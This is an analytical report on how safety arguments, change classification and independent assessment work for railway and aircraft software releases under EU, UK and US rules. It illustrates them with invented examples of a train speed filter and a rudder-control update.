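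They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones to make its case look strong. A card can't prevent this, but an assessor could check who raised each doubt and be wary if every card came from the team that wrote the argument and was marked "mitigated". The cards are new, and Gohar and colleagues present two case studies but no trial with engineers who maintain safety cases.

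### Where automatic checks stop

A tool can reliably find evidence that describes an old version. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate propose giving each piece of evidence a version number and a list of its inputs and their versions. In their fuel-monitor example, one analysis lists version 1.0 of the software architecture as an input. When the architecture moves to version 1.1, a tool can mark the analysis as out of date. They had not built or tested such a tool, but the check is a simple comparison.

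Repairing a safety argument depends on having a complete list of its inputs. *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis* (Cârlan and Gallina, 2020) presents reusable arguments that refer to every work product from the safety lifecycle, so that a later analysis would not miss any, and tries them on a simplified airbag system.

On the train, a version check would flag the timing analysis and the steady-speed test report, because both used release 3.2. It would miss A1, the assumption about false readings, which has no version number and may still be true. But in release 3.3, A1 now allows a situation that the software handles too slowly, and someone has to notice this by thinking about the filter.

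| Step | What a tool can do | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise the challenge | Compare versions and watch failure data | Whether an unwritten assumption has changed |
| Trace the damage | Follow every arrow in the diagram | Which marked items are false alarms, and why |
| Choose a repair | Calculate margins and estimate costs | Whether a weaker claim is still safe enough |
| Carry it out | Rerun tests and analyses | Whether the new results support the claim |

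Kelly and McDermid had a tool that followed their rules, and found it vital for anything beyond a trivial example. They did not think a tool could assess the impact of a change mechanically, so the engineer directed it. Jaradat and Bate likewise say that, in GSN generally, developers can trace a change through the diagram by following rules but need expert judgement to decide whether the marked claims are still valid.

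Newer proposals, including the continuous assurance framework that reserves manual review for high-stakes claims, leave a similar share of the work to people. If the train's developer relaxes the limit to 0.4 seconds, a tool can confirm that 0.398 is less than 0.4 and add 4.4 metres to each stopping distance at 160 km/h. The braking engineer still has to decide whether those distances are acceptable when the rails are wet and the brakes are worn.

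## Deciding how large a change is

Whether a release counts as a small or a large change largely determines how closely anyone outside the company examines it. A small change may need only a recorded reason, while a large one can require independent assessment, a new authorisation, or compliance with rules that regulators wrote after the original approval. The party seeking approval usually makes the first classification, often before the design is complete.

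The terms "major" and "significant" are confusing because different rules use them to classify changes by different criteria. An aircraft change can be major without being significant, and a railway software change that is minor under EN 50716 may still be significant under EU law.

### Major and minor changes to railway software

Whether the supplier classifies a change as major or minor determines how much of EN 50716 applies to old software. At every integrity level, the supplier sends the recorded justification for this choice to the validator. From SIL 1 upwards, the assessor also evaluates the justification and records the result in the Software Assessment Report.

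Under CENELEC, this decision is meant to establish whether the existing maintenance methods are adequate. The clause sets no size limit and gives no examples, so a ten-line change could be major. For the new speed filter, the supplier might argue that the same team and tools can handle the work. The assessor could reply that the existing methods weren't adequate for this function because the old requirements set no limit on delay and no old test measured it.

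### The six criteria for a significant change

EU law has a separate test for changes to the railway system. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) covers technical, operational and organisational changes. The "proposer", who may be a train operator, track owner, maintenance company or manufacturer, first considers whether the change affects safety. If it does, and the country has no rule of its own, the proposer uses expert judgement and six criteria to decide whether the change is significant.

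The table applies the criteria to the new speed filter, with some invented details.

| Criterion | What the proposer considers | The new speed filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, allowing for safety barriers outside the system | A train passes a danger point at speed, unless the driver brakes first |
| Novelty | What is new to the sector or to the organisation | A common technique, but new to this supplier |
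| Complexity | How complex the change is | A few lines of code that affect timing and stopping distances |
| Monitoring | Whether anyone can monitor the change in service and intervene | Logs show brake requests but not a delay of a tenth of a second |
| Reversibility | Whether the operator can go back to the old system | The operator can reinstall release 3.2 |
| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes that nobody judged significant | None |

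Software often does well on reversibility, since EN 50716 requires a rollback procedure for every new release.

The regulation has no scores or weights for combining the answers. One expert could call the filter significant because the worst case is a collision. Another could conclude the opposite, citing the driver, the small amount of code and the easy return to release 3.2. I would put little weight on the driver, who may watch the speed less closely when software also monitors it.

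If the change is significant, the proposer must follow the regulation's risk management process, which includes independent assessment. If it isn't, the proposer uses its own safety method and keeps enough documentation to justify the decision. A change that is not significant can therefore still be relevant to safety, as a participant pointed out in a webinar whose organisers' answers appear in SaRS (2021). The organisers also warn that the decision rests on a preliminary description of the change and may need revising as the design develops.

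The European Commission (2013) has since amended the regulation, but the consolidated text of August 2015 still ties the process to the same six criteria. Industry bodies asked for easier and clearer rules in EIM's *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025) so that the sector would apply the method more. On 24 June 2026, a committee of EU member states backed a mandate for the EU Agency for Railways (ERA) to review this and related safety methods. According to the Swedish transport agency's report of the meeting, *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (Transportstyrelsen, 2026), the Commission told the committee that the distinction between significant and non-significant changes needed clearer definitions. ERA still has to draw up a work plan and make a recommendation, so new definitions will probably take some time.

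Great Britain has its own version of the regulation. The rail safety body RSSB expects an updated text and plans to review its advice towards the end of 2026, according to its *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment*.

### Changes to an authorised rail vehicle

A train also needs an authorisation. Regulation (EU) 2018/545 (European Commission, 2018) sorts changes to an authorised vehicle type into four categories. The technical files in the table describe each subsystem and accompany the declarations that the subsystem meets the rules. Basic design characteristics are the main parameters that define the vehicle type, such as maximum speed.

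| Category | What the change does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Stays within the technical files | Existing declarations and authorisation remain valid |
| (b) | Departs from the technical files but leaves the basic design characteristics alone | Possible new checks and updated files |
| (c) | Alters a basic design characteristic without requiring a new authorisation | Updated files and a new version of the type in the European register |
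| (d) | Meets a legal criterion for a new authorisation | A new authorisation before use |

The same categories apply to individual vehicles, except that a replacement part fitted during maintenance needs no authorisation if its functions and performance are identical to the original's. A spare computer running release 3.2 would qualify, but one running release 3.3 would not, because release 3.3 reacts more slowly.

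One criterion for category (d) is that the work may adversely affect the vehicle's "overall safety level". Companies and authorities interpret that phrase differently, according to UNIFE (2026), the association of European rail suppliers. For example, the speed filter could fall into category (d) because it delays braking, but it also prevents needless emergency braking, which can injure standing passengers. UNIFE wants to replace this test with the older question of whether the change is significant and relevant to safety.

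NLF Norm's *EU legislation on the interoperability of the railway system* lists one amendment to the 2018 regulation, made in 2020. Further amendments to the rules on categories were under discussion in January 2026.

### Major and minor changes to aircraft

Aviation classifies changes as minor or major. Under section 21.93 of the US rules, a minor change has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major (eCFR, *Changes to Type Certificates*, online edition as of 17 August 2026).

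The classification determines how a change is approved. A company may approve a minor change by a method acceptable to the FAA before it submits any supporting data. For a major change, it must submit the data and show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the applicable requirements. Under eCFR's *§ 21.19 Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a sufficiently extensive change requires a new type certificate for the whole aircraft.

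The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nearly the same definition in point 21.A.91, but adds environmental characteristics and operational data such as crew training. Under the guidance in EASA's *21.A.90A Scope*, a change is major if, for example, it alters an operating limitation, requires a considerable amount of new evidence, or affects a function whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

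EASA also has three tests for software developed under its current guidance, which recognises DO-178C. They apply when a failure would have at least a "major" effect, which here means a grade of severity below hazardous and catastrophic. The change is major if any of these is true:

- The developer changes executable code at level A or B, unless the only difference is a parameter value within a range already verified for the previous approval.
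- The software moves up or down from level A, B or C.
- The developer changes level C code deeply, for example by re-engineering it for a new processor.

An ordinary correction to level C code meets none of these conditions, so it can be minor if it has no appreciable effect in other ways. A tiny edit can still be major because of its effect on security. One of EASA's examples is opening a network port between a protected system and a less protected one, if this creates a new path for attack.

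According to EASA, approved design organisations in Europe classify changes and approve minor ones under their own privileges. Under a draft EASA text on procedures for companies without design organisation approval, named people sign each proposed classification before the agency approves it.

In the United States, too, the certificate holder makes the first classification. An undated FAA draft policy, *Classification of Type Design Changes That Would Materially Alter Safety Critical Information*, would prevent the holder from classifying a change to a large passenger or cargo aircraft as minor if it materially alters "safety critical information". That information includes the design and failure modes of any system that changes the flight path without a command from the crew.

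### Whether newer rules apply

Section 21.101 separately governs which version of the rules a change must meet. If a company applies in 2026 to change an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1995, the change and the areas it affects must by default meet the 2026 rules. The company may use an older version if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant, that an area is unaffected, or that the newer rule would add little to safety or be impractical. The older version can't predate the one in the aircraft's type certificate.

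A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions used for its certification are no longer valid. New software rarely changes an aircraft's shape or structure, so the criterion about assumptions matters most for a release. In July 2026, the advisory committee asked the FAA to define the phrase about assumptions.

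The regulator makes this decision, unlike the significance decision in railways. A slow project may also have to meet newer rules, because an application for a large passenger aircraft lasts five years. If the FAA hasn't approved the change by then, the company has to reapply or move to a later application date.

### Three changes in both systems

Three invented changes show how the tests work:

- **Corrected text.** A developer fixes a misspelled word on a train driver's display or a pilot's display.
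- **A parameter within a verified range.** The train's door software treats the train as stopped below 1 km/h. The operator wants 3 km/h so that the doors unlock sooner, and testers have already verified every value from 0 to 5. On the aircraft, engineers adjust a gain, the number that sets how strongly the flight controls respond to the pilot.
- **A new function.** The train starts braking automatically for stations. The aircraft rolls itself level without a command from the pilot.

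| Test | Corrected text | Parameter in verified range | New function |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 50716 | Minor | Probably minor | Major |
| Regulation 402/2013 | No effect on safety | Affects safety, so the six criteria decide | Almost certainly significant |
| Regulation 2018/545 | (a) or (b) | (b), or (d) if it may make the train less safe | Probably (d) |
| 14 CFR 21.93 | Minor | Depends on how the aircraft handles | Major |
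| EASA 21.A.91 | Minor, unless in level A or B code | Probably major for flight controls | Major |
| 14 CFR 21.101 | Older rules can apply | Older rules can apply | Newer rules if certification assumptions fail |

A spelling correction on a display can be hard to classify. If a train's technical file names the software version, a new version deviates from the file, so the change belongs in category (b). On a pilot's main display, the misspelled word may be in level A code. If it is, a strict reading of EASA's software tests makes the correction a major change, though the applicant can ask EASA to reclassify it.

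For the parameter, "already verified" means that the software works correctly at the new value, not that the value is safe in use. If the doors unlock at 3 km/h, the vehicle is still moving at about 0.8 metres per second, and a passenger who steps out may fall. The door tests would still pass, because the doors unlock at the speed the operator chose.

EASA's exception for parameters applies only to the software test, so the applicant still has to consider what the function does. A change should be major in any case if it affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. Since these are usually the functions that need level A or B software, the exception may seldom make a change minor by itself. EASA's examples of major changes include gain adjustments that make an aircraft handle worse. EASA tells applicants to consult the agency when in doubt.

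The new self-levelling function is easy to classify, but deciding whether section 21.101 requires the newer rules takes some thought. If the original certification assumed that only the pilot commands a roll, the function makes that assumption false and the newer rules apply. If the aircraft already had an autopilot that could roll it, it is less clear whether they apply.

### The incentive to classify low

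A lower classification saves time and money. UNIFE reports that operators lose the use of their fleets for long periods while an authority processes a category (d) application. The operators' association CER also wants a faster and cheaper process, especially when companies modify whole fleets (*Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process*, 2026). This pressure can influence even an honest engineer, because the criteria leave room for judgement and everyone on the project would prefer the lower classification.

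All these rules rely on written reasons or on a regulator's finding, but they differ in who sees the decision before release.

| Decision | Who decides first | Who else sees it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Major or minor, EN 50716 | Supplier | Validator, and the assessor from SIL 1 |
| Significant or not, 402/2013 | Proposer | Nobody outside has to, if the answer is "not significant" |
| Category (a) to (d), 2018/545 | Whoever manages the change | For (b) and (c), the authority if that party doesn't hold the type authorisation |
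| Major or minor, aviation | Applicant or certificate holder | Depends on the powers that the regulator has given the company |
| Significant or not, 14 CFR 21.101 | FAA | The FAA makes the decision |

EN 50716 has the strongest check on decisions a company makes for itself, because an assessor evaluates low classifications as well as high ones. Regulation 402/2013 has the weakest, because a company that judges a change "not significant" no longer needs the independent assessor who might have questioned that judgement.

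For vehicles, the check on a change's category depends on who makes the change. A company that doesn't hold the type authorisation must notify the authority of a category (b) or (c) change, and the authority has four months to object if the category is wrong. For a category (b) change, the holder only has to keep the information available. Holders know their designs best, which is a reason to trust them, but they also make many of the changes.

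UNIFE would go further and keep authorities out of every category except (d). It also objects to authorities using (d) by default for old vehicles with incomplete records. This objection is partly reasonable, because a costly authorisation can discourage an operator from fitting safer equipment. But without records, nobody can show how far the vehicle already differs from its approved design. UNIFE's wording also seems to remove the four-month check, which is the only routine outside review of many of these decisions.

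ERA, by contrast, is gradually phasing out the proposer's choice between "no impact", "insignificant" and "significant" for trains, according to the Czech rail authority, Drážní úřad. It wants an independent safety assessment report with every authorisation, whatever the proposer thinks of the change. This removes much of the incentive to choose a lower category, but it also means assessing some changes that don't need it.

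### Splitting one change into several

A company can also stay below a threshold by dividing a change. Suppose the operator raises the door setting from 1 to 3 km/h in equal steps over four releases. Each step adds only 14 centimetres per second to the train's speed past the platform, and an expert could reasonably call each one insignificant.

The additionality criterion in 402/2013 is meant to prevent this. According to the regulation's introduction, the proposer has to count earlier changes back to the date the regulation took effect or the last time someone applied its full process to that part of the system, whichever is later. In the fourth release, the proposer therefore has to judge the whole increase from 1 to 3 km/h.

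In aviation, section 21.101 has a similar safeguard. The FAA considers a change together with all previous relevant design changes, but only to decide which version of the rules applies. The definitions of a minor change in 21.93 and 21.A.91 don't mention earlier changes, so a company could approve a series of minor changes without considering their combined effect.

The vehicle categories have the same gap. A category (b) change departs from the technical files, which the company then has to update. The next change is compared with the updated files, so the combined size of four small changes never shows up.

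Teams often split a change without intending to avoid scrutiny. A team that releases every month delivers a large function in pieces, and small releases are easier to test and reverse. Several companies may also change the same train. If the manufacturer adjusts the door software and the maintenance company later fits slower door motors, each may keep its own justification and never see the other's. The additionality criterion works only if someone keeps a single list of these changes for the whole train and gives it to whoever proposes the next one.

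## Independent assessment of railway software releases

Companies make many railway changes without outside review. A release that takes the longest approval route in the EU needs the agreement or opinion of a verifier, a validator, a software assessor, an assessment body, a notified body and an authorising authority. Their work overlaps, and only some of them can stop a release.

### From the supplier to permission to run

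Suppose release 3.3 in the train example runs on the on-board computer of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the EU's common system for supervising trains. The team has closed the open risk in its record by allowing 0.4 seconds for the brake request, and new calculations show that trains still stop in time. The supplier has judged the change significant under Regulation 402/2013. It is also applying for a new vehicle authorisation because braking now starts later.

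| Who checks | What they receive | What they may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | The documents, code and test reports from each phase | A clean verification report |
| Validator | All development evidence, including the verifier's reports | Release of the software |
| Software assessor | Every project document, from the start of the project | A favourable assessment report |
| Assessment body | The supplier's plans, hazard log and risk assessment | A favourable safety assessment report |
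| Notified body | Evidence that the equipment meets EU technical specifications | A certificate of conformity |
| Authorising authority | The application, with certificates, reports and the supplier's declarations | Permission to run |

The order is approximate, since the software assessor and the assessment body should both start while the supplier is still planning.

The validator, the notified body and the authority can each hold up release 3.3 by withholding something the supplier needs. The software assessor and the assessment body can only write an unfavourable report, which may well lead a customer or an authority to refuse the software. The assessment clause in EN 50716 gives the assessor no power to block a release.

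The software must be able to identify its own version, and the supplier keeps a record of which release each installation received. CENELEC requires the verifier to check this record after permission is granted, so someone should notice if a train still has an old release.

### Verifier, validator and assessor

The verifier works phase by phase. For release 3.3, the verifier checks that the design meets the 0.4-second limit in the requirements and that a test measures it. The verifier's reports list errors, assumptions and any departure from the verification plan. Developers may run some tests, and the verifier can accept the results if the documentation is complete and the verifier explains why in the report.

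The validator examines the finished software and its intended use. They check that verification is complete, sort the remaining deviations by risk, and can require or carry out more audits, analyses and tests. The validation report identifies the exact baseline and any known deficiencies that affect how the railway can use the software. Under CENELEC's rules, nobody may release the software for operation until the validator authorises it.

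The assessor evaluates the supplier as well as the software, including the competence of the staff, the independence of their roles, the change management system and the techniques chosen for the integrity level. The assessor must agree the validation plan, including whether to attend the tests, and may ask for more verification and validation. Starting early can prevent delays. If the assessor sees in the plan that no test covers two false readings in a row, the supplier can add one with little extra work, whereas the same request a week before the release review could delay the release.

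An assessor can rely on an earlier assessor's report. The new assessor has to check that the earlier one found a high enough integrity level and that the software suits its new use and environment. This saves work when a supplier reuses an operating system that another assessor has already examined. A report on release 3.2 doesn't cover release 3.3, because the supplier has modified the software.

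CENELEC gives two reasons for separating these roles. People who work independently are less likely to share a misconception, and people who judge safety should not face pressure from colleagues, managers or commercial interests. The rules become stricter as the integrity level rises.

| Rule | Basic Integrity | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiers and validators don't write requirements, designs or code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
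| The validator isn't the project manager or configuration manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The validator neither manages nor reports to anyone who writes requirements, designs or code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody acts as tester for a component they specified, designed or coded | No | Yes | Yes |
| A second person reviews any testing that a verifier or validator did | No | Yes | Yes |
| An assessor independent of the project team examines the software | No | Yes | Yes |
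| The validator doesn't report to the project manager | No | No | Yes |
| A second validator reviews any verification that a validator did | No | No | Yes |

At SIL 2, a validator can refuse a release that their own manager has promised to deliver. The rules on reporting lines mention only validators, so verifiers have less protection at every integrity level. Basic Integrity software, such as a diagnostic log, needs a verifier and a validator but no assessor.

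### The EU assessment body

Regulation 402/2013 requires a different assessor, the assessment body, when the proposer judges a change significant. According to Jovicic's *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, the assessment body uses similar methods to the software assessor but also covers operational and organisational changes. It normally needs accreditation or formal recognition, which means an outside organisation has checked its competence and independence. The note predates EN 50716, but that standard, like the one before it, doesn't require software assessors to be accredited.

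The assessment body works in four steps:

1. It studies the change and how the proposer has organised the work.
2. It plans its assessment around what it considers the highest risks, whatever the proposer's own ranking.
3. It examines a sample of the work, reports problems as it finds them and follows them until the proposer resolves them or they remain open.
4. It writes a report with its conclusions, including any points on which the proposer disagrees.

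In step 3 the body examines "vertical slices" of the evidence, each following one high-risk subject from end to end. For release 3.3, it might start with the hazard of a train passing a danger point and trace it to the 0.4-second limit, the filter, the acceleration test and the stopping distances. The body doesn't have to show the proposer its detailed plan in advance, because the proposer might then put most effort into the parts the body intends to examine.

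The body may point out a problem but may not design the solution, because it would later have to judge its own design. For example, it could find the evidence for 0.4 seconds too weak, but it couldn't recommend a particular filter. It may give general advice on good practice or on interpreting a standard.

The assessor's conclusions don't bind the proposer. According to Jovicic, a proposer who disagrees must justify and document the disagreement, and can then declare that all identified hazards are under control. The proposer is responsible for safety and may know the system better than the assessor. Even so, a supplier acting as proposer could overrule the only outside body that had examined its risk assessment in depth, and the authority would have to notice the disagreement in the report.

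### Stricter rules for ETCS

An ETCS on-board computer is an "interoperability constituent", a component that its maker can have certified separately from the train. Suppliers had asked whether an ordinary software assessor could assess such products, and the European Union Agency for Railways said no in its *Guidance on the independent assessment of CCS ICs* (2020). A supplier can use the CENELEC standards to manage the risks, but an accredited or recognised assessment body must carry out the independent assessment that those standards require. For release 3.3, one body would therefore do the work listed in two rows of the first table.

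The supplier can't avoid this by hiring an ordinary assessor first and making the assessment body rely on the assessor's report, because the body would then be responsible for work it had neither planned nor supervised. A supplier who tries this may pay for the same assessment twice.

Under the guidance's interpretation, the ETCS rules require manufacturers to put all their changes through the regulation's risk management process. On that interpretation, a manufacturer can't avoid the assessment body by calling an ETCS change "not significant", although proposers of other railway changes can.

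The European Union Agency for Railways also wants the assessment to cover reliability, availability and maintainability where they affect safety. If release 3.3 kept shutting down, for example, each shutdown might be safe in itself, but trains would spend more time running under fallback procedures with less protection. The agency's guidance isn't legally binding, and it explains the 2019 text of the ETCS rules, so a supplier should check the version now in force.

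### The notified body and the authority

A notified body checks a product against the EU's technical specifications for interoperability, the common requirements that let trains cross borders. Jovicic calls this work "standard based checks" and contrasts it with the professional judgement an assessment body must exercise. For example, the notified body might check that the on-board computer handles messages from the track as required, while the assessment body would ask whether the supplier had identified everything that could go wrong.

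| Party | Main question | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Software assessor | Does the software meet EN 50716 and suit its purpose? | The supplier or the customer |
| Assessment body | Has the proposer identified the hazards and controlled them? | Usually the proposer |
| Notified body | Does the product meet the EU specifications? | The applicant |
| Authorising authority | May the vehicle run? | The law, with some choice for the applicant |

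The work overlaps most where a technical specification requires a risk assessment. The notified body must make sure that this assessment has been properly checked. It can do this itself if it meets the criteria for an assessment body, or subcontract the work to one, but it stays fully responsible for the result. EU law requires the bodies to avoid repeating one another's work, and one organisation can hold several of these roles if it qualifies for each.

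The application for permission to run goes to ERA if the train will run in more than one member state. For a train that stays in one country, the applicant can choose between ERA and the national safety authority. The authority must take the proposer's declaration into account and, according to Jovicic, can't ask for more checks or risk analyses unless it demonstrates a substantial safety risk.

This prevents an authority from making a supplier repeat work that another country has already accepted. It also makes the last check depend heavily on the earlier ones. If the assessment body overlooked the later brake request, the authority would have little reason to look for it and would need good grounds before asking. An authority that finds poor work can complain to the organisation that accredited the assessment body, and that organisation can restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation.

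Great Britain has kept most of this structure since leaving the EU. The Office of Rail and Road authorises vehicles, and approved bodies do what notified bodies do in the EU, using British technical specifications. Assessment bodies still work under the British version of Regulation 402/2013.

### Changes to positive train control in the United States

Positive train control is the American counterpart of ETCS supervision. It must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, unauthorised entry into work zones, and movements through switches in the wrong position. The Federal Railroad Administration's proposed rule *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024) reports that 37 railroads must have it on the tracks they control and that it operates on nearly 59,000 route miles.

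The host railroad, which controls the track, submits a safety plan to the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), and the FRA certifies the system before it carries traffic. Before making certain changes to the system or the plan, the railroad must file a request for amendment and wait for approval. If the request includes a "material modification" of a signal or train control system, the FRA publishes a notice and invites public comment. The FRA notice *Long Island Rail Road's Request To Amend Its Positive Train Control System* (2026) records a request filed on 21 May 2026. Another FRA notice, *Amtrak's Request To Amend Its Positive Train Control Safety Plan*, records material modifications that Amtrak requested in November 2025.

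The US process is far more open than the European one, in which an assessment body needs the proposer's permission to show its full plan even to an authority. How much the public can contribute depends on how much the railroad discloses. The FRA has told railroads to include enough non-confidential information in their filings for the public to comment.

The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2021) changed how railroads submit requests for amendment (RFAs), as the agency expected railroads to keep improving their systems. Two industry associations had asked for an easier process in August 2020. Luczak reports in *FRA OKs PTC RFA Process* that the FRA let certain railroads with a common type of system use an alternative process for some material modifications.

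The federal rules in the eCFR require modifications to follow the processes documented for the original product, and regression tests to cover every scenario that the change affects, in both normal and fallback operation. One group of systems works on top of existing signals without meeting the full set of fail-safe design principles, and each later modification of such a system must keep safety at least as high as before. Release 3.3 might have difficulty meeting that rule, because its brake request comes later. The railroad would have to show that fewer needless emergency stops make up for the delay, whereas under EN 50129 it would only have to show that the reduction in safety was acceptable.

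Independent assessment is less routine in the United States than in Europe. A third party has to assess the system only if the FRA's associate administrator decides this is necessary under criteria elsewhere in the rules. Where practicable, the FRA makes that decision by the time it reviews the original plans, so a later software release doesn't automatically require a third-party assessment, though the FRA's own staff still review the request.

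When the FRA requires a third party, its independence rules are stricter than those in EN 50716. The railroad, or an association of railroads, must pay the assessor. The supplier may not own or control the assessor or share an owner with it, and the assessor may not take part in developing the system. FRA staff may accompany the assessor. The final report must state every party's position on each weakness found and list any documents the assessor requested but didn't receive.

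Installing a release can itself create a risk, because the railroad may have to switch the system off to do it. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration proposed requiring nine more items of information from any railroad planning such an outage, including safety analyses and evidence that the outage would be as narrow and short as possible. In 2023, unplanned failures outside the trains' own equipment also stopped the system from starting up on about 236 passenger trains and 894 freight trains.

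### When the supplier pays or employs the assessor

EN 50716 says commercial gain should not influence safety judgements, but lets the supplier choose the assessor and even employ them, provided the assessor is organisationally independent of the project. Regulation 402/2013 likewise lets the proposer choose the assessment body, which may be part of the proposer's own company. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, requires them to be free from any financial pressure that could affect the result.

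An assessor who depends on the supplier for future work probably cannot be completely free of pressure to approve a release. Delaying a SIL 4 release can cost the supplier a lot of money, and the supplier decides who will assess the next one. An in-house assessor may also hope for promotion within the company. Assessors from within the company may also share its misconceptions. If everyone at the supplier has always treated speed filters as harmless, even an honest colleague from another department may think so too.

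Jovicic defends in-house assessment because some railway fields have so few experts that a proposer can't always find one outside the company, and competence may then matter more than full independence. In the train example, an outsider who knew little about braking might never ask where the 0.3 seconds came from. Accreditation offers some protection, because an assessment body that loses it can no longer do most of this work, but the accrediting organisation can only act on poor work if it hears about it.

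The shortage of experts is a good reason to let people with inside knowledge take part, but a weaker one for letting the supplier choose and pay the person who signs the report. EN 50716 allows the customer to appoint the assessor, and for SIL 3 and SIL 4 software that seems the better choice. The customer isn't neutral either, because it wants its trains back in service, but it has to use the software for decades. The appointed assessor could still bring in scarce specialists, since ISO/IEC 17020 lets an inspection body use employees of other organisations if they work under its management.

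### Whether assessment finds faults

None of these rules and guides gives figures on how many faults assessors find, and accidents can't supply them. The Hong Kong incidents show the harm that faulty signalling software can do, but not how often an assessor caught a fault in time.

Sampling gives some idea of what to expect. Suppose an assessor audits 20 of a system's 200 software modules, chosen at random, and recognises every faulty module among those 20.

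- If one module is faulty, the audit has a 10% chance of finding it.
- If ten modules are faulty, the chance of finding at least one is 66%.
- To raise that second figure to 95%, the assessor would have to audit 51 modules.

A random audit is much better at exposing a bad habit, such as skipping reviews, than at finding a single mistake. The American rules are suited to finding such habits because they require the reviewer to pick safety-critical modules at random to judge whether the developers followed the standards throughout.

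A faulty release often contains just one mistake, so its assessor needs a targeted sample. The assessor can start with the changed modules, then check those that the impact analysis labels as affected. Because the labels can be wrong, the assessor should also check some "not affected" entries, beginning with those for functions that could cause the most harm.

Assessment bodies may already hold better evidence in their private files. Jovicic expects each body to log every problem it raises, with its priority and how the proposer resolved it. If ERA collected these logs without company names, it could count the safety-related faults that assessors found after the supplier's own validator had finished. A low count would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that assessors miss faults or that suppliers work more carefully when they expect an assessor. Giving several assessors the same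 documents with known faults planted in them would separate these explanations and show whether in-house assessors miss more than outside ones.

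## Independent assessment of aerospace software releases

The developer's own staff first check each new version of aircraft software. The regulator then examines as much of their work as it considers necessary, often through employees of the manufacturer who are authorized to act on the regulator's behalf. Aviation has no equivalent of the railway software assessor, who judges a whole project and writes a report on it.

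### From change request to installation

In an invented example, an airliner's flight-control program moves the rudder automatically to stop the aircraft swaying from side to side. Airlines complain that the swaying takes too long to die out at high altitude, so version 7.3 raises the rudder's maximum speed to 2.5 degrees a second, from 2 in version 7.2. The software is level A, and the FAA approved it in 2011 under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C.

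The rudder's higher speed in version 7.3 removes a safety margin. A faulty sensor could make the program push the rudder steadily to one side, and the aircraft's safety assessment assumes that a pilot would switch the function off within 4 seconds. The tail fin can withstand 10 degrees of rudder at cruising speed. The rudder would take 5 seconds to get that far in version 7.2, which gives the pilot a second to spare, but only 4 seconds in version 7.3.

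| Stage | Who acts | What happens to version 7.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change request | Manufacturer | Asks the software developer for a faster rudder |
| Impact analysis | Manufacturer and developer | List the affected items and classify the change as major |
| Planning | Manufacturer, then regulator | The manufacturer submits a plan, and the regulator decides how closely to look |
| Development and verification | Developer | One engineer writes the code and another checks it |
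| Quality assurance | Separate staff at the developer | Confirm that the team followed its plans |
| Review | Regulator or its representatives | Examine a sample of the evidence |
| Inspection and flight test | Inspectors and test pilots | Confirm that the aircraft has the right version, then fly it |
| Approval | Regulator or an authorised organisation | Approves the changed design |
| Installation | Airline mechanics | Load version 7.3 and check its part number |

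### Independence under DO-178C

In DO-178C, independent verification means that someone other than the author of an item checks it, or that a tool does the equivalent work. The checker can be a colleague on the same team. For quality assurance, independence also includes the authority to ensure that the team corrects problems.

The number of objectives that need independence rises steeply with the software level.

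| Software level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 |
| B | 69 | 18 |
| C | 62 | 5 |
| D | 26 | 2 |

At levels C and D, only quality assurance objectives require independence. A programmer working on level C software may therefore verify their own code, provided that quality staff confirm the work followed the plan. Level B requires a second person for some important checks, such as whether the code matches its detailed requirements. Level A requires a second person for more checks, including those of the test procedures and results.

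DO-178C does not specify whom a verifier reports to. It also has no equivalent of the validator in the railway standard EN 50716, who must be outside the project manager's control at SIL 3 and SIL 4.

For version 7.3, a second engineer compares the code with the new requirement of 2.5 degrees a second. Even an engineer who does this perfectly might not notice that the pilot has lost a second, because the 4-second assumption is in the aircraft's safety assessment, not in the software requirements. The separate process for the whole aircraft has to catch that problem.

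### What the FAA examines

Under its 2018 order on software approval, the FAA relies mainly on sampling the developer's evidence and doesn't repeat the verification. A reviewer might trace one requirement through design and code to a test result, or read the timing analysis and the quality assurance records. Reviewers can work from their own desks or visit the developer to question staff and see the test equipment.

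A reviewer who traced the figure of 2.5 degrees a second from the system requirements to the tests would find no discrepancy. To find the 4 seconds, they would have to start one step earlier, in the safety assessment. The 2017 edition of the FAA's order included the analyses behind a system's safety classification among its examples of what to sample, but the 2018 edition left them out. Other FAA specialists can still review the safety assessment, but a software reviewer now has less reason to open it.

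The FAA decides how much to sample based on the software level, the novelty of the design, the applicant's experience and other factors. The order includes optional worksheets for this decision. One worksheet scores the project, and a high score means less FAA involvement. At level A, a score above 130 lowers the suggested involvement from high to medium.

The worksheet's maximum score is 212 points, of which 170 depend on the company's experience, ability and record and on the quality of the FAA's representatives on the project. The other 42 depend on the system and its software. A manufacturer with an excellent reputation could therefore reach "medium" with a level A program that scored nothing for simplicity or familiarity. The worksheet has no line for the size of a change or the quality of its impact analysis.

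The FAA also checks that official tests use the right software, so that test pilots do not approve the behaviour of the wrong version. Before a test counts towards approval, an inspector confirms that the files came from the developer's controlled library, that staff followed the approved instructions for building and loading them, and that the part number in the equipment is correct. Before a flight test, another inspection confirms that the right version is installed on the aircraft and starts properly.

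The manufacturer must submit a few summary documents, including the plan and the accomplishment summary, and provide anything else on request. The FAA may also decide not to take part in these exchanges. In that case, according to the FAA's 2017 circular on airborne software, the manufacturer only has to produce the required data to meet the objectives for dealing with the regulator.

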